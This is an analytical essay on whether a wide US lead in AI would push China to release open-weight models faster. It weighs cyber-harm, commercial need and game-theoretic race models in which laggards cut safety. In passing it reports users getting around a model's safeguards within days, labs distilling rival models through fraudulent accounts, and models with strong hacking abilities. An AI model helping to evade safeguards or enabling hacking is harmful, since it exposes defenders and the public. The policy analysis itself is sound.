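The formula treats China as one decision-maker that adds up gains and losses. Schneider objects in ChinaTalk's scenarios that the gains from openness, such as good publicity abroad and trouble for Western AI companies, are spread out, while the harms fall on a "paranoid security state" that doesn't want hacking tools to spread. The security services have more power to stop a release than those who would gain from it have to push it through. In the good invented case, with a benefit of 5 and an added harm of 1, the officials who decide will hold the model back if they give the harm six times as much weight as the benefit.

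Schneider thought a single incident could be enough. For example, someone in the state might write a memo reporting that a separatist group abroad had used a Chinese open model to steal and leak Party documents, which would shock the whole system. A loose precedent is the New York Times's 2012 reporting on the money of elite Chinese politicians. Schneider recalled that it changed how the government thought about letting its people read foreign news, although the reporting hadn't required any hacking.

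Ottinger thought Beijing was calmer than that. The Chinese state has long had a system for collecting unknown software flaws, so it is used to having many of them, and it believes it has domestic insurgents under control. Ottinger expected the real embarrassment to come from abroad, for example if a cyberattack shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in Pakistan. But the state security minister didn't sound calm in his September article on AI hacking. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) had already reported in July that worries about American models such as Mythos were pushing China to guard its own more closely. So at least some officials saw a stronger American model as a reason to restrict Chinese ones.

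Kevin Xu replied to Schneider on ChinaTalk that publishing the weights hardly matters once the state has secured its own infrastructure, because so few people can run a very large model. Xu said a malicious group would need its own cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, while Zakaria estimated about a dozen for Kimi K3. Zakaria was probably thinking of one running copy and Xu of a large operation, but a single copy can do a lot of damage. Schneider also doubted that attackers would have to build anything themselves, since someone would provide the computing power, just as banks have helped sanctioned countries move money.

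Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful attack, which supports Schneider and Zakaria. An attacker who can rent computing power that cheaply doesn't need millions of dollars for chips. Xu's plan to police the companies that own the hardware could still work, but only if nearly all of them cooperated, including those outside China and the United States.

Sheehan took a position between the two. Sheehan had heard from friends in cybersecurity that the field expects a chaotic period, after which defenders will have patched the known flaws and rewritten important software to be provably secure. On this view, later models like Mythos will eventually stop finding new holes. China could wait out the dangerous period, secure its own systems and then keep the benefits of open weights. Schneider asked what would happen if new dangers kept turning up and a two-month delay became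 six.

If Xu is right about hardware, *p*₁ is low whether China is three generations behind or level. That gives Beijing a reason to keep publishing weights, but not to release faster when it is behind. In Sheehan's view the lead does matter, because with a long lead, American models find flaws in widely used software well before a Chinese model can, and the dangerous period may be nearly over when the Chinese model arrives. This helps China only if someone writes the patches and Chinese organisations install them, and patching has been slow so far.

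### Users, money and influence

The labs' own history supports the argument from need well. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* explains that most Chinese labs first published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Uren recalls that Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that openness was "necessary" for people to use the company's models.

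American restrictions add to the demand for Chinese models. Many users disliked Fable's safeguards, and Zakaria suggested on ChinaTalk that a Chinese Mythos without them would be excellent publicity for Beijing if no major incident followed. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) argues that when Washington limits access to American models while Chinese weights remain free to download, other countries have more reason to build on a model that nobody can switch off.

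Delaying a release costs a lab money because it has only a short time to earn from a model before a better one replaces it. If a model would sell well for six months, a three-month review costs the lab about half of that income. But how long a model sells well depends on how quickly competitors, including other Chinese labs, release better ones, which has little to do with the size of the US lead. A lab three generations behind could delay a release without losing much income if the leader released new models slowly.

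A larger lead may also reduce what a release earns. Zakaria expected customers to choose the cheaper Chinese model once the difference in quality was too small to care about. With a gap of two or three generations, more customers would care about the difference. Ottinger thought Chinese models were already good enough for many everyday tasks, so demand would not disappear, but *B* could rise or fall as the lead grows.

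The need for money and the need for users also favor different kinds of release. Schneider complained that a lab can't make money from open weights because it gives them away. In ChinaTalk's staged-release story, Z.ai sells the full GLM 6 as a service and publishes only a weakened version. A lab short of cash has a reason to release quickly, but it may prefer a closed model.

The remaining premise, that officials share the labs' urgency, is harder to establish. Sheehan offered some support for it on ChinaTalk, saying that the government cracks down on companies when it feels confident about Chinese technology and gives them more room when it feels insecure, as it did after ChatGPT. A large American lead would presumably make it insecure again. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026), policy analysts expected tighter rules as Chinese models closed the gap, which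 fits the same pattern. This is the best evidence for Ottinger's side, but a Chinese model that closes the gap is also more dangerous in absolute terms, and officials may be reacting to that. If so, they would treat a Mythos-level Chinese model just as carefully when the Americans were three generations ahead.

### When the lead would tip the decision

The harm argument holds if attackers can already download a model that hacks about as well as the new Chinese one, or can use one without effective checks. A large American lead makes this true only if American companies publish the weights of strong models or stop guarding their older ones. Otherwise, a Chinese open-weight release would still give attackers hacking abilities they didn't have, even if the strongest American systems were ten generations ahead.

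A large US lead might make Chinese officials more willing to approve a release even where it does little to reduce the harm the release would add. In ChinaTalk's staged-release story, regulators let the whole world use GLM 6 after OpenAI publishes an open model that is equally capable overall but has reduced hacking skills. That model would be little use to hackers, so it hardly changes how much harm GLM 6 could add. But an official who is afraid of being blamed for approving a release can now say that the Americans went first, and this excuse is more convincing the further ahead the Americans are.

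The argument from need is strongest when the remaining danger is modest and the lab is losing customers while it waits. It can't justify a very dangerous release by itself. In the bad invented case, *B* would have to more than triple, from 5 to over 15. A large lead could plausibly shorten a staged release, so that the public gets a paid service or a weakened set of weights some months earlier. The security services would also have to believe that China's own systems could withstand a Mythos-level model before Beijing would knowingly allow its unrestricted release.

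## The case that a large lead leaves China patient

Zakaria asked whether China would rush or whether its leaders are "completely taking things at their own pace". The second possibility can mean three things. Suppose Beijing would spend six months checking a Mythos-level model if the United States were six months ahead.

- If the lead doesn't affect China's choices, Beijing would still take six months when the United States was two years ahead.
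- If a larger lead makes China more cautious, it would take longer, perhaps nine months.
- If China is slow for reasons of its own, such as censorship reviews or officials who fear blame, we know only that it takes six months now. The review could still shrink to three as the lead grew.

Much of the evidence for Chinese patience shows how China behaves at today's gap, and we have little evidence of how it would react to a wider one. China could therefore be slow now and Ottinger could still be right that a large lead would speed up its releases. Schneider and Zakaria thought that Beijing sees AI as a normal technology, much like the internet, which a country should spread as widely as possible while keeping its cybersecurity in order. A government with that view might release models quickly however far ahead the US was.

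The fullest argument for patience has four premises:

1. Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through industry.
2. A better model turns into national power only slowly.
3. A follower can learn from the leader's methods and accidents.
4. China will accept inferior chips for years in order to build its own.

If all four are true, each month behind costs China little, and it gains something by waiting.

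### What Beijing wants from AI

The main evidence for the first premise is AI Plus, a programme that China's cabinet, the State Council, set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These headline targets measure use, so a factory can help meet them by installing any model that works, including an old one. A related plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims to put three to five general-purpose models into deep use across the sector.

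In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that Chinese leaders take AI very seriously as a way to strengthen the economy, but don't organise their policy around being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do basically any mental work a human can. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed that American labs are pursuing AGI while China focuses on applying AI. But he also thought the idea of a race was more "baked into" China's politics and economy than America's, which doesn't fit well with a patient China.

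AI Plus does create some pressure for speed, because its deadlines are close and it promotes open-source models at home and abroad. To get AI into most new devices by 2027, the government needs plenty of models on the market soon. It doesn't need models that can break into a bank's computer systems for this, since a textile mill or a hospital can do most of its work with weaker ones. AI Plus therefore gives Beijing a reason to release ordinary models quickly but little reason to hurry with dangerous ones, as long as labs can remove or block the dangerous abilities.

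### How slowly a better model becomes power

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed the world.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They want to make such steps faster, so their argument is about where the delays are, and a determined government could shorten some of them.

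How far a delay sets China back depends partly on how long each country takes to put a new model to full use. Suppose both countries take ten years, at a steady rate, and China gets an equivalent model two years after the United States. China's use then trails by at most 20 percentage points. If full use takes only three years, the same delay leaves China as much as 67 points behind. If the United States needs ten years but China needs only eight, both reach full use at the same time despite the delay.

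This is roughly what Chinese leaders would have to believe to stay calm about a lead of two or three generations. The belief is reasonable for factories and hospitals but much less so for hacking, because an intelligence agency can use a new model without retraining a workforce or waiting for approval. Chhabra of Anthropic argued similarly on the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that even six to nine months with superior hacking abilities matters a great deal for national security.

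### What a follower can learn

Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a leader often helps its competitors advance. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, so they could put their effort into it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

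Chinese labs also learn directly from American models. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All this makes it cheaper to be second, which weakens the case for racing to build frontier models.

The advantage has limits. In April, an article in the Chinese business outlet Founder Park, translated by ChinaTalk, called it an illusion that Chinese companies would soon catch up. Founder Park argued that if American companies stop offering their best models to the public, followers can't distil them and will struggle even to find out how they work. This hasn't happened yet, since Anthropic put Fable on sale two months later, although Fable's classifiers do withhold its strongest hacking abilities from ordinary customers. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention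 decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that can't be downloaded.

When China decides whether to release a model, the leader's accidents are more useful to it than the leader's methods. Beijing could watch Fable's launch and withdrawal in June and learn, without taking the risk itself, that users find ways around new safeguards within days. But this is unlikely to make China more cautious as the lead grows, because with a longer lead China would already have learned most of these lessons and would have less to wait for.

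### Doing without the best chips

The most striking evidence of patience is that China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips even after the Trump administration allowed their sale. The host of The Cognitive Revolution raises this in *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode with the head of the Beijing safety group Concordia AI. A country in an all-out race for AGI would presumably buy every chip it could get. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, said that labs want to buy from Nvidia but regulators forbid it because they worry about giving Washington leverage.

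Under this policy, Chinese labs have to spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips, though they now treat the shortage of computing power as something to manage, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The State Council's AI Plus document calls for breakthroughs in domestic chips and for "patient capital", money from investors who can wait years for a return. Beijing also seems to value time in its diplomacy. CSIS's *A Confident Beijing Welcomes President Trump* notes that the one-year trade truce of October 2025 gave Beijing more time to build up its technology.

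There are two problems with using Beijing's refusal of American chips as evidence about releases. First, Chinese labs have been able to rent those chips abroad, so Beijing has not yet felt the full effect of its policy. We may learn how patient it is when the November export rule closes that route. Second, refusing chips slows the development of models but may encourage labs to release them, because a lab without enough chips to serve its customers can post the weights and let others run the model on their own hardware.

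### Zhang's condition

Irene Zhang argued on ChinaTalk that China's patience would depend on how much the United States gained from its lead. If better models added little to US growth or military strength, Beijing would conclude that putting AI to use is hard and that China had time. If the gains were large, Zhang thought an unrestricted release would probably become more likely.

Zhang started from the scenario in which the Chinese state keeps the best model for itself. That does China little harm as long as such models add little to any country's economy. Once these models were visibly helping American companies pull ahead, Chinese companies would need them too, and withholding them would hurt China's economy.

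In the earlier invented case, a release would add 15 units of harm. Suppose each month of testing and patching removes a fifth of the harm that remains, so the first month prevents 3 units, the second 2.4, the third 1.9, and so on. Suppose also that China loses a fixed amount every month until it releases the model. China should keep waiting as long as the harm prevented by another month is greater than that monthly loss.

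| Monthly cost of waiting | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 9 months |
| 1 unit | 5 months |
| 2 units | 2 months |
| More than 3 units | None |

The size of the lead affects this calculation only if it raises the monthly cost, which is Zhang's point. Judging by these numbers, growing American power would shorten a staged release well before it led to an unrestricted one. The monthly cost would have to be six times as high as in the top row to justify no delay at all.

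The calculation assumes that releasing the model stops the loss. That is plausible if China is losing customers or its factories lack good AI, but not if the threat is a weapon. An American cyberweapon would be just as dangerous to China even if anyone could download a Chinese one. Beijing would respond by giving its model to the army and the ministries, which it could do in secret. Zhang's condition puts economic and military gains together, but I think an economic gain is a reason for China to get models to companies quickly, while a military gain is a reason to build faster and keep the results private.

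### What Beijing could see

To act on Zhang's condition, Chinese leaders would have to judge whether the American lead was turning into power. They could look at several things:

| Area | Signs that China has time | Signs that the lead is becoming power |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | US productivity grows at about its old rate | Productivity grows much faster, above all in companies that use the best models |
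| Science | Results stay in papers and trials | American companies bring new drugs and materials to market much sooner |
| Weapons | The military runs trials and signs contracts | US forces field weapons that China can't counter |
| Hacking | Attacks on China look like earlier ones | Intruders keep getting in through flaws nobody knew about |
| Access | American companies sell their best models widely | Washington keeps the best models for itself and its allies |

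Most of these signs would be hard to read. Productivity figures take years to show a trend, and a victim may never discover a skillful hack. Schneider also pointed out that there is about ten times as much computing power outside China as inside it, so the rest of the world could run far more AI agents even with equally good models. Beijing might then see America getting richer and blame the gap in models, even though releasing a Chinese model would not ease the shortage of chips.

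Access is the easiest sign to observe, and Washington has already restricted it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the June order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States and cited national security. The order lasted less than three weeks, but a Chinese official could easily take it as proof that the Americans considered these models a strategic asset.

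Some people in China would also take restrictions as a sign of how large the lead is. In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described a common Chinese view that the United States offers negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. On this view, a large lead makes American requests for restraint less credible, so Beijing may act independently rather than be patient.

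### Mythos as a weapon

The American lead has come closest to meeting Zhang's condition in hacking, so hacking offers a partial test. In August, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing feared Mythos could be used as a weapon. According to OODA Loop's summary of the report, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, officials also worried about other American models and questioned why Anthropic wouldn't let China use its systems for normal purposes.

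The Chinese officials had no immediate plans to act against American AI companies, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. They were preparing countermeasures, such as sanctions or adding the companies to a list of restricted entities, in case Washington moved first. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* notes that such measures would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China. Beijing also wanted a friendly mood for Xi's visit to the United States, due on 24 September, which may explain some of the restraint.

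In April, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC wrote that Project Glasswing included no Chinese security companies. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found serious flaws, but Chinese companies would have to find and fix those flaws themselves. The analysts expected this to leave important systems exposed for longer, and thought the "generational gap" in security technology might widen.

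Other reactions were calmer. ChinaTalk found that Chinese technology media mostly respected Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. An anonymous security researcher said that Mythos lowered the skill needed for an attack, so it made sense to let big companies check their own systems first.

Outsiders had heard conflicting accounts of the government's view. In May, Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that some people who dealt with the Chinese bureaucracy found officials relaxed, because they had long dealt with cyber threats and saw this as one more, while others found them "pretty shook". Both accounts could be true of different ministries. By August, worried officials at least were talking to Bloomberg's sources, though anonymous accounts just before a summit can also be a form of bargaining.

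If officials are alarmed, it isn't obvious that they should want faster releases, because they can get a strong model to the most important Chinese defenders without posting the weights. Anyone who wants to hack the US in return has even less reason to publish, because publication would help American defenders find the flaws that Chinese hackers hope to exploit.

Resentment at being shut out gives China a reason to release models faster, since a powerful Chinese model that anyone can download would embarrass Anthropic. But a model with weaker hacking skills would embarrass Anthropic just as much.

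The Chinese state may already have a use for a private model. On the podcast, Zhang described October 2025 guidance from the CAC that tells government agencies not to enter secrets into AI models unless the models are meant to handle them. This implies that such models exist or that the CAC expects them to. Even so, three of Zhang's colleagues gave the state-held scenario only a 15% chance.

The little we know of Beijing's response suggests that it leans towards guarding its models. The plans in the Bloomberg account were aimed at American companies, and the account contained nothing about releasing Chinese models sooner. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's July speech, could not tell whether the reported talk of limiting access to Chinese open models came from concern about safety or fear of leaking technology. These signs run against the suggestion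 in Zhang's condition that American hacking power would make Beijing release its models more freely.

The obvious counterexample is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released two months after the Bloomberg report, despite official alarm. But Moonshot had said that it reduced the model's hacking skills, so officials may have approved the release believing the model was weaker.

### Do China's leaders expect superintelligence?

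China's patience may also rest on a mistake. If its leaders are calm because they think of AI as a better internet, they could change their minds suddenly when something convinces them that it is more than that. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian quotes Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who was relieved in December 2025 that China did not seem very focused on AGI, but warned that the later a country recognizes AGI's importance, the worse off it will be. Gewirtz recalled a recent change of this kind in Washington, where senior Trump officials who had openly mocked AI safety began to take it seriously within about a month of Anthropic's first briefings on Mythos.

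Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes a line about exploring paths to AGI, separate from work on general-purpose models, but its executive summary does not mention AGI. China's leaders have heard the idea, because Zheng Nanning, a professor who works on machines that perceive and act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a meeting Xi chaired.

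Other analysts think that the West has underestimated China's ambitions. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the party-state now sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it while also spreading AI through the economy. An article in The Wire China likewise calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment shows China isn't "AGI-pilled". Arcesati writes in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing, AI is unlike any other general-purpose technology, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it sees AI as just another internet.

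The sceptic in ChinaTalk's written debate *An anon asks the question* replies, fairly, that China has been heavily committed to AI for a decade, but for years this meant facial recognition, surveillance and industrial automation. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't show that China's leaders expect superintelligence. On balance I think Qian's description fits best. There is evidence that the leaders are interested in superintelligence and have allowed for the possibility of it, but their targets with numbers and dates are about adopting AI.

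Even if Beijing did decide to race, Qian expects it would not rush to build the kind of software superintelligence that American labs have in mind. Many Chinese scientists believe that human-level AI will need robots that learn by acting in the world, which is slower than having software rewrite itself.

If China's leaders realized late how much AI matters, that also might not speed up releases. A leader who came to believe that one model could decide the balance of power would want to control it and would be unlikely to let a company give it away, which makes a state-held model more likely. The possibility of a late realization is therefore a strong reason to doubt that China will stay patient about building models, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will be careful about what it publishes.

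### A lead that grows by itself

The patience argument holds only if China can still catch up later. That may be false if AI speeds up AI research, because the US's better models would then help it extend its lead.

There is now some evidence of this. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated Anthropic and estimated that its progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI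 researchers at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and American labs double their pace while Chinese labs keep theirs. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the lead grows by one month every month. It would reach 17 months, or two clear generations, in 11 months. If Chinese labs sped up by 50%, that would take 22 months.

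Chinese labs are probably speeding up too. According to Qian, MiniMax said in February that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and a state-backed lab in Shanghai said its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this self-improvement, so people looking for the American term could easily miss the speedup.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that the acceleration will keep compounding. They see a widening gap between how well AI does tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Arbel and Tokson add that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that, unless the gains were truly exponential, a follower would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. They expect hardware and electricity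 to become the limiting factors. China is strong in electricity and weak in chips, so it is unclear whether this would favour China or the US.

METR's estimate covers a single company, and one doubling of speed need not lead to another, but even one doubling makes patience risky. Kapoor and colleagues' best argument, that organisations change slowly, applies much more to hospitals and factories than to an AI lab, which can adopt its own new model the day it is ready. A lead could therefore become very large before it showed up in the American economy. Under Zhang's condition, Beijing would see nothing alarming in that economy and decide that it had time.

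If Chinese leaders did notice, they would have good reason to race to build, and to reconsider their refusal of Nvidia's chips. Faster releases would help much less. Publishing weights brings a lab users and outside improvements, but not the chips it needs to run thousands of AI researchers. It would also let American labs study whatever Chinese labs had discovered.

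## What race models and an experiment say about the side behind

Economists have modelled technology races since the late 1970s, and several recent models are about AI. These models differ on whether a country far behind will release its AI systems faster, because they start from different assumptions.

Race models differ on who an accident harms. If it harms only the side that caused it, the side behind can treat the danger as one more downside to weigh. If it harms everyone, the side behind also has to consider accidents its rival may cause. The models also differ on whether the side behind can still win.

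Race models also differ in what falling behind changes. In some, it changes how hard the laggard works to catch up, which is racing to build. In others, it changes how much danger the laggard accepts, which is closer to racing to deploy. A country could easily put in less effort and take less care at the same time, so a result about effort doesn't carry over to releases.

Some models don't help answer the question. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, so neither is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a gap in capability, but partly on the grounds that a laggard "faces the temptation to cut corners", which may be true but is what we want to find out.

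### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

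A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth less than *s* − Δ to it, because its AI would probably cause a disaster more often than the leader's. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore stays out of the way as long as

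(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if the gap is larger than *e*. The risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. With enmity at 0.8, the numbers look like this:

| Gap (Δ) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Second team could win only with safety below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 |
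| 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.20 |

In every row, the second team does at least as well by losing as by winning, so it lets the leader win. It makes this choice at every gap only because the leader adjusts its safety level. If the leader were just 0.2 ahead and still chose a safety level of 0.75, the second team could win with a level just under 0.55, and it would prefer that to the 0.15 it gets from losing.

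This supports Anthropic's view that a close race is dangerous and a wide lead lets the leader take care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the formula for the average risk when the teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 0.8 and close capabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 79%. If neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own, Armstrong and colleagues' model would give 69%.

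Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply similar reasoning to states developing a dangerous military technology. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close.

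Both models favour patience for a team that is far behind. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when the first team builds its AI, so the second team never has to decide whether to release anything. Zakaria's question is about what happens after that point, when American labs have already released stronger models. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their level of safety only once, at the start, so a team that is behind can't wait, learn and catch up.

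### Followers who give up

In older economic models of patent races, such as those by Fudenberg and three co-authors (1983) and by Harris and Vickers (1987), firms respond to each other's progress, and a firm that is far enough behind reduces its effort or drops out. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

Research costs money even if it fails, and only the winner gets the patent. If the patent is worth $100 million and staying in the race costs another $10 million, a firm should quit once its chance of winning falls below 10%. A wide gap can reduce its chance below that level, even if it would have spent the money in a close race.

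Frontier AI differs from a patent race because a lab can come second and still sell its model. Chinese labs already earn money from models that trail the best American ones by months, so they have a reason to continue even if they never expect to lead. The discouragement effect also concerns how much effort a lab makes, not whether it releases its models. A lab that gives up on the frontier still has its existing models, and it might publish their weights because it no longer has a position to protect.

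A follower also has less reason to quit if the leader's progress helps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower does its own research and also picks up what the leader has learned. Picking up the leader's knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month, so it helps more when the gap is wide.

In a simplified version, the leader makes one month of progress each month, the follower makes 0.8 months of progress through its own research, and leaks close 5% of the gap each month. The gap settles at four months, because leaks then give the follower the other 0.2 months of progress it needs to keep pace. If export controls cut the follower's own research to 0.5, the gap settles at ten months. It could reach 20 months only if the follower did no research of its own. To lead by two or three full generations, the United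 States would therefore probably have to stop most of the leaks as well as restrict chips.

### Followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, is closer to the question about releases because the players in its model decide when to deploy. In the model, a player that is behind may either give up or gamble.

In one race model, two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait to learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely and be sure of success,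 as long as its rival doesn't get there too.

Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which again measures enmity, and a disaster lowers the payoff by 1. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, so *e* is less than 1.

A single turn shows the laggard's choice. Suppose the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys early, it causes a disaster with probability *d*, wins with probability *w*, and otherwise loses anyway. Deploying is worth the risk if

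*e* × (*w* + *d*) > *d*

With no chance of winning, the laggard should never deploy, because *e* is less than 1. Now set the risk of disaster at 11%, a value Stafford and colleagues use in one of their examples:

| How bad defeat is, compared with a disaster | Chance of winning needed to justify early deployment |
|---|---|
| 30% as bad | 26% |
| 60% as bad | 7% |
| 90% as bad | 1% |

A state that only mildly minds defeat waits unless its technology is quite likely to succeed, while a state that dreads defeat will go ahead even when success is very unlikely.

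The full model, in which both states also think about later periods, gives a similar pattern. Stafford and colleagues compare it to the end of a foot race. Runners who are tied are unlikely to cheat if they may get caught, and runners far behind accept that they have lost, but a runner who is somewhat behind knows that cutting a corner is the only way left to win. Under a fairly wide range of assumptions, a race with a capable, hostile laggard is more dangerous than a tied one. The tied race is more dangerous if the laggard is less capable or less hostile.

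Removing the assumption that the top level of knowledge is safe let Stafford and colleagues compare a small gap with a large one. The large gap was the most dangerous situation if enmity was high and even the laggard's technology had a good chance of working, and the safest otherwise. So a larger American lead could make China more reckless or more careful, depending on what Beijing believes a weaker model can still achieve.

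Ottinger's point about uneventful American releases also fits this model. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever the risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. If a year of uneventful American releases lowered Beijing's estimate of the risk from 18% to 15%, Beijing might stop waiting. Making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because states that would have waited now deploy.

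But deploying in this race model means using a new technology to gain a decisive advantage, such as fielding a cyberweapon, whereas posting an AI model's weights gives the technology to everyone, including the rival. Releasing weights could win China users and goodwill, but it is hard to see how releasing an AI model two or three generations behind would win a strategic contest. If Beijing cares mainly about that contest, *w* is close to zero and the race model predicts that China will wait. But *w* could be fairly high if Beijing cares about market share in countries that can't afford or can't get American AI models.

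A wide gap could also affect the chance of a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the model, when leadership is very valuable, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is within a middle range. A bigger American lead may therefore not always make talks with China easier.

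### If only the leader's model is dangerous

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", or slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would do this out of self-interest, without a government making them. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

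Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can change that speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a slower, steady speed *g*. Disaster becomes possible when the better of the two AIs is above this threshold, and the danger stays the same or grows as that AI moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

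Until then, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's AI improves. The strengths of these two effects are α and β respectively. The firms' choices depend on how dangerous it is to race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. In one of their examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

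| Effective hazard in this example | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and permanent restraint is impossible |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Restraint is stable, and racing at full speed regardless of danger is not |

Here "stable" means that neither firm can do better if only it changes its strategy. So the model has a middle range in which two firms could both prefer to slow down but still race, because each expects the other to race.

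Under restraint, the leader slows or pauses while the follower develops at full speed, however large the gap. Once the follower draws level, both slow down together. Catching up creates no danger, because the danger depends only on the better AI. The follower also profits more as its AI improves. If it slowed down before drawing level, waiting would become less attractive to the leader.

This is the mathematical counterpart of Ottinger's harm argument, with the added harm in the release formula set to zero. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the added harm is zero rather than prove it. The assumption fits a danger such as losing control of the most advanced AI in existence, but not hacking, where a weaker model can still add danger if anyone can download it.

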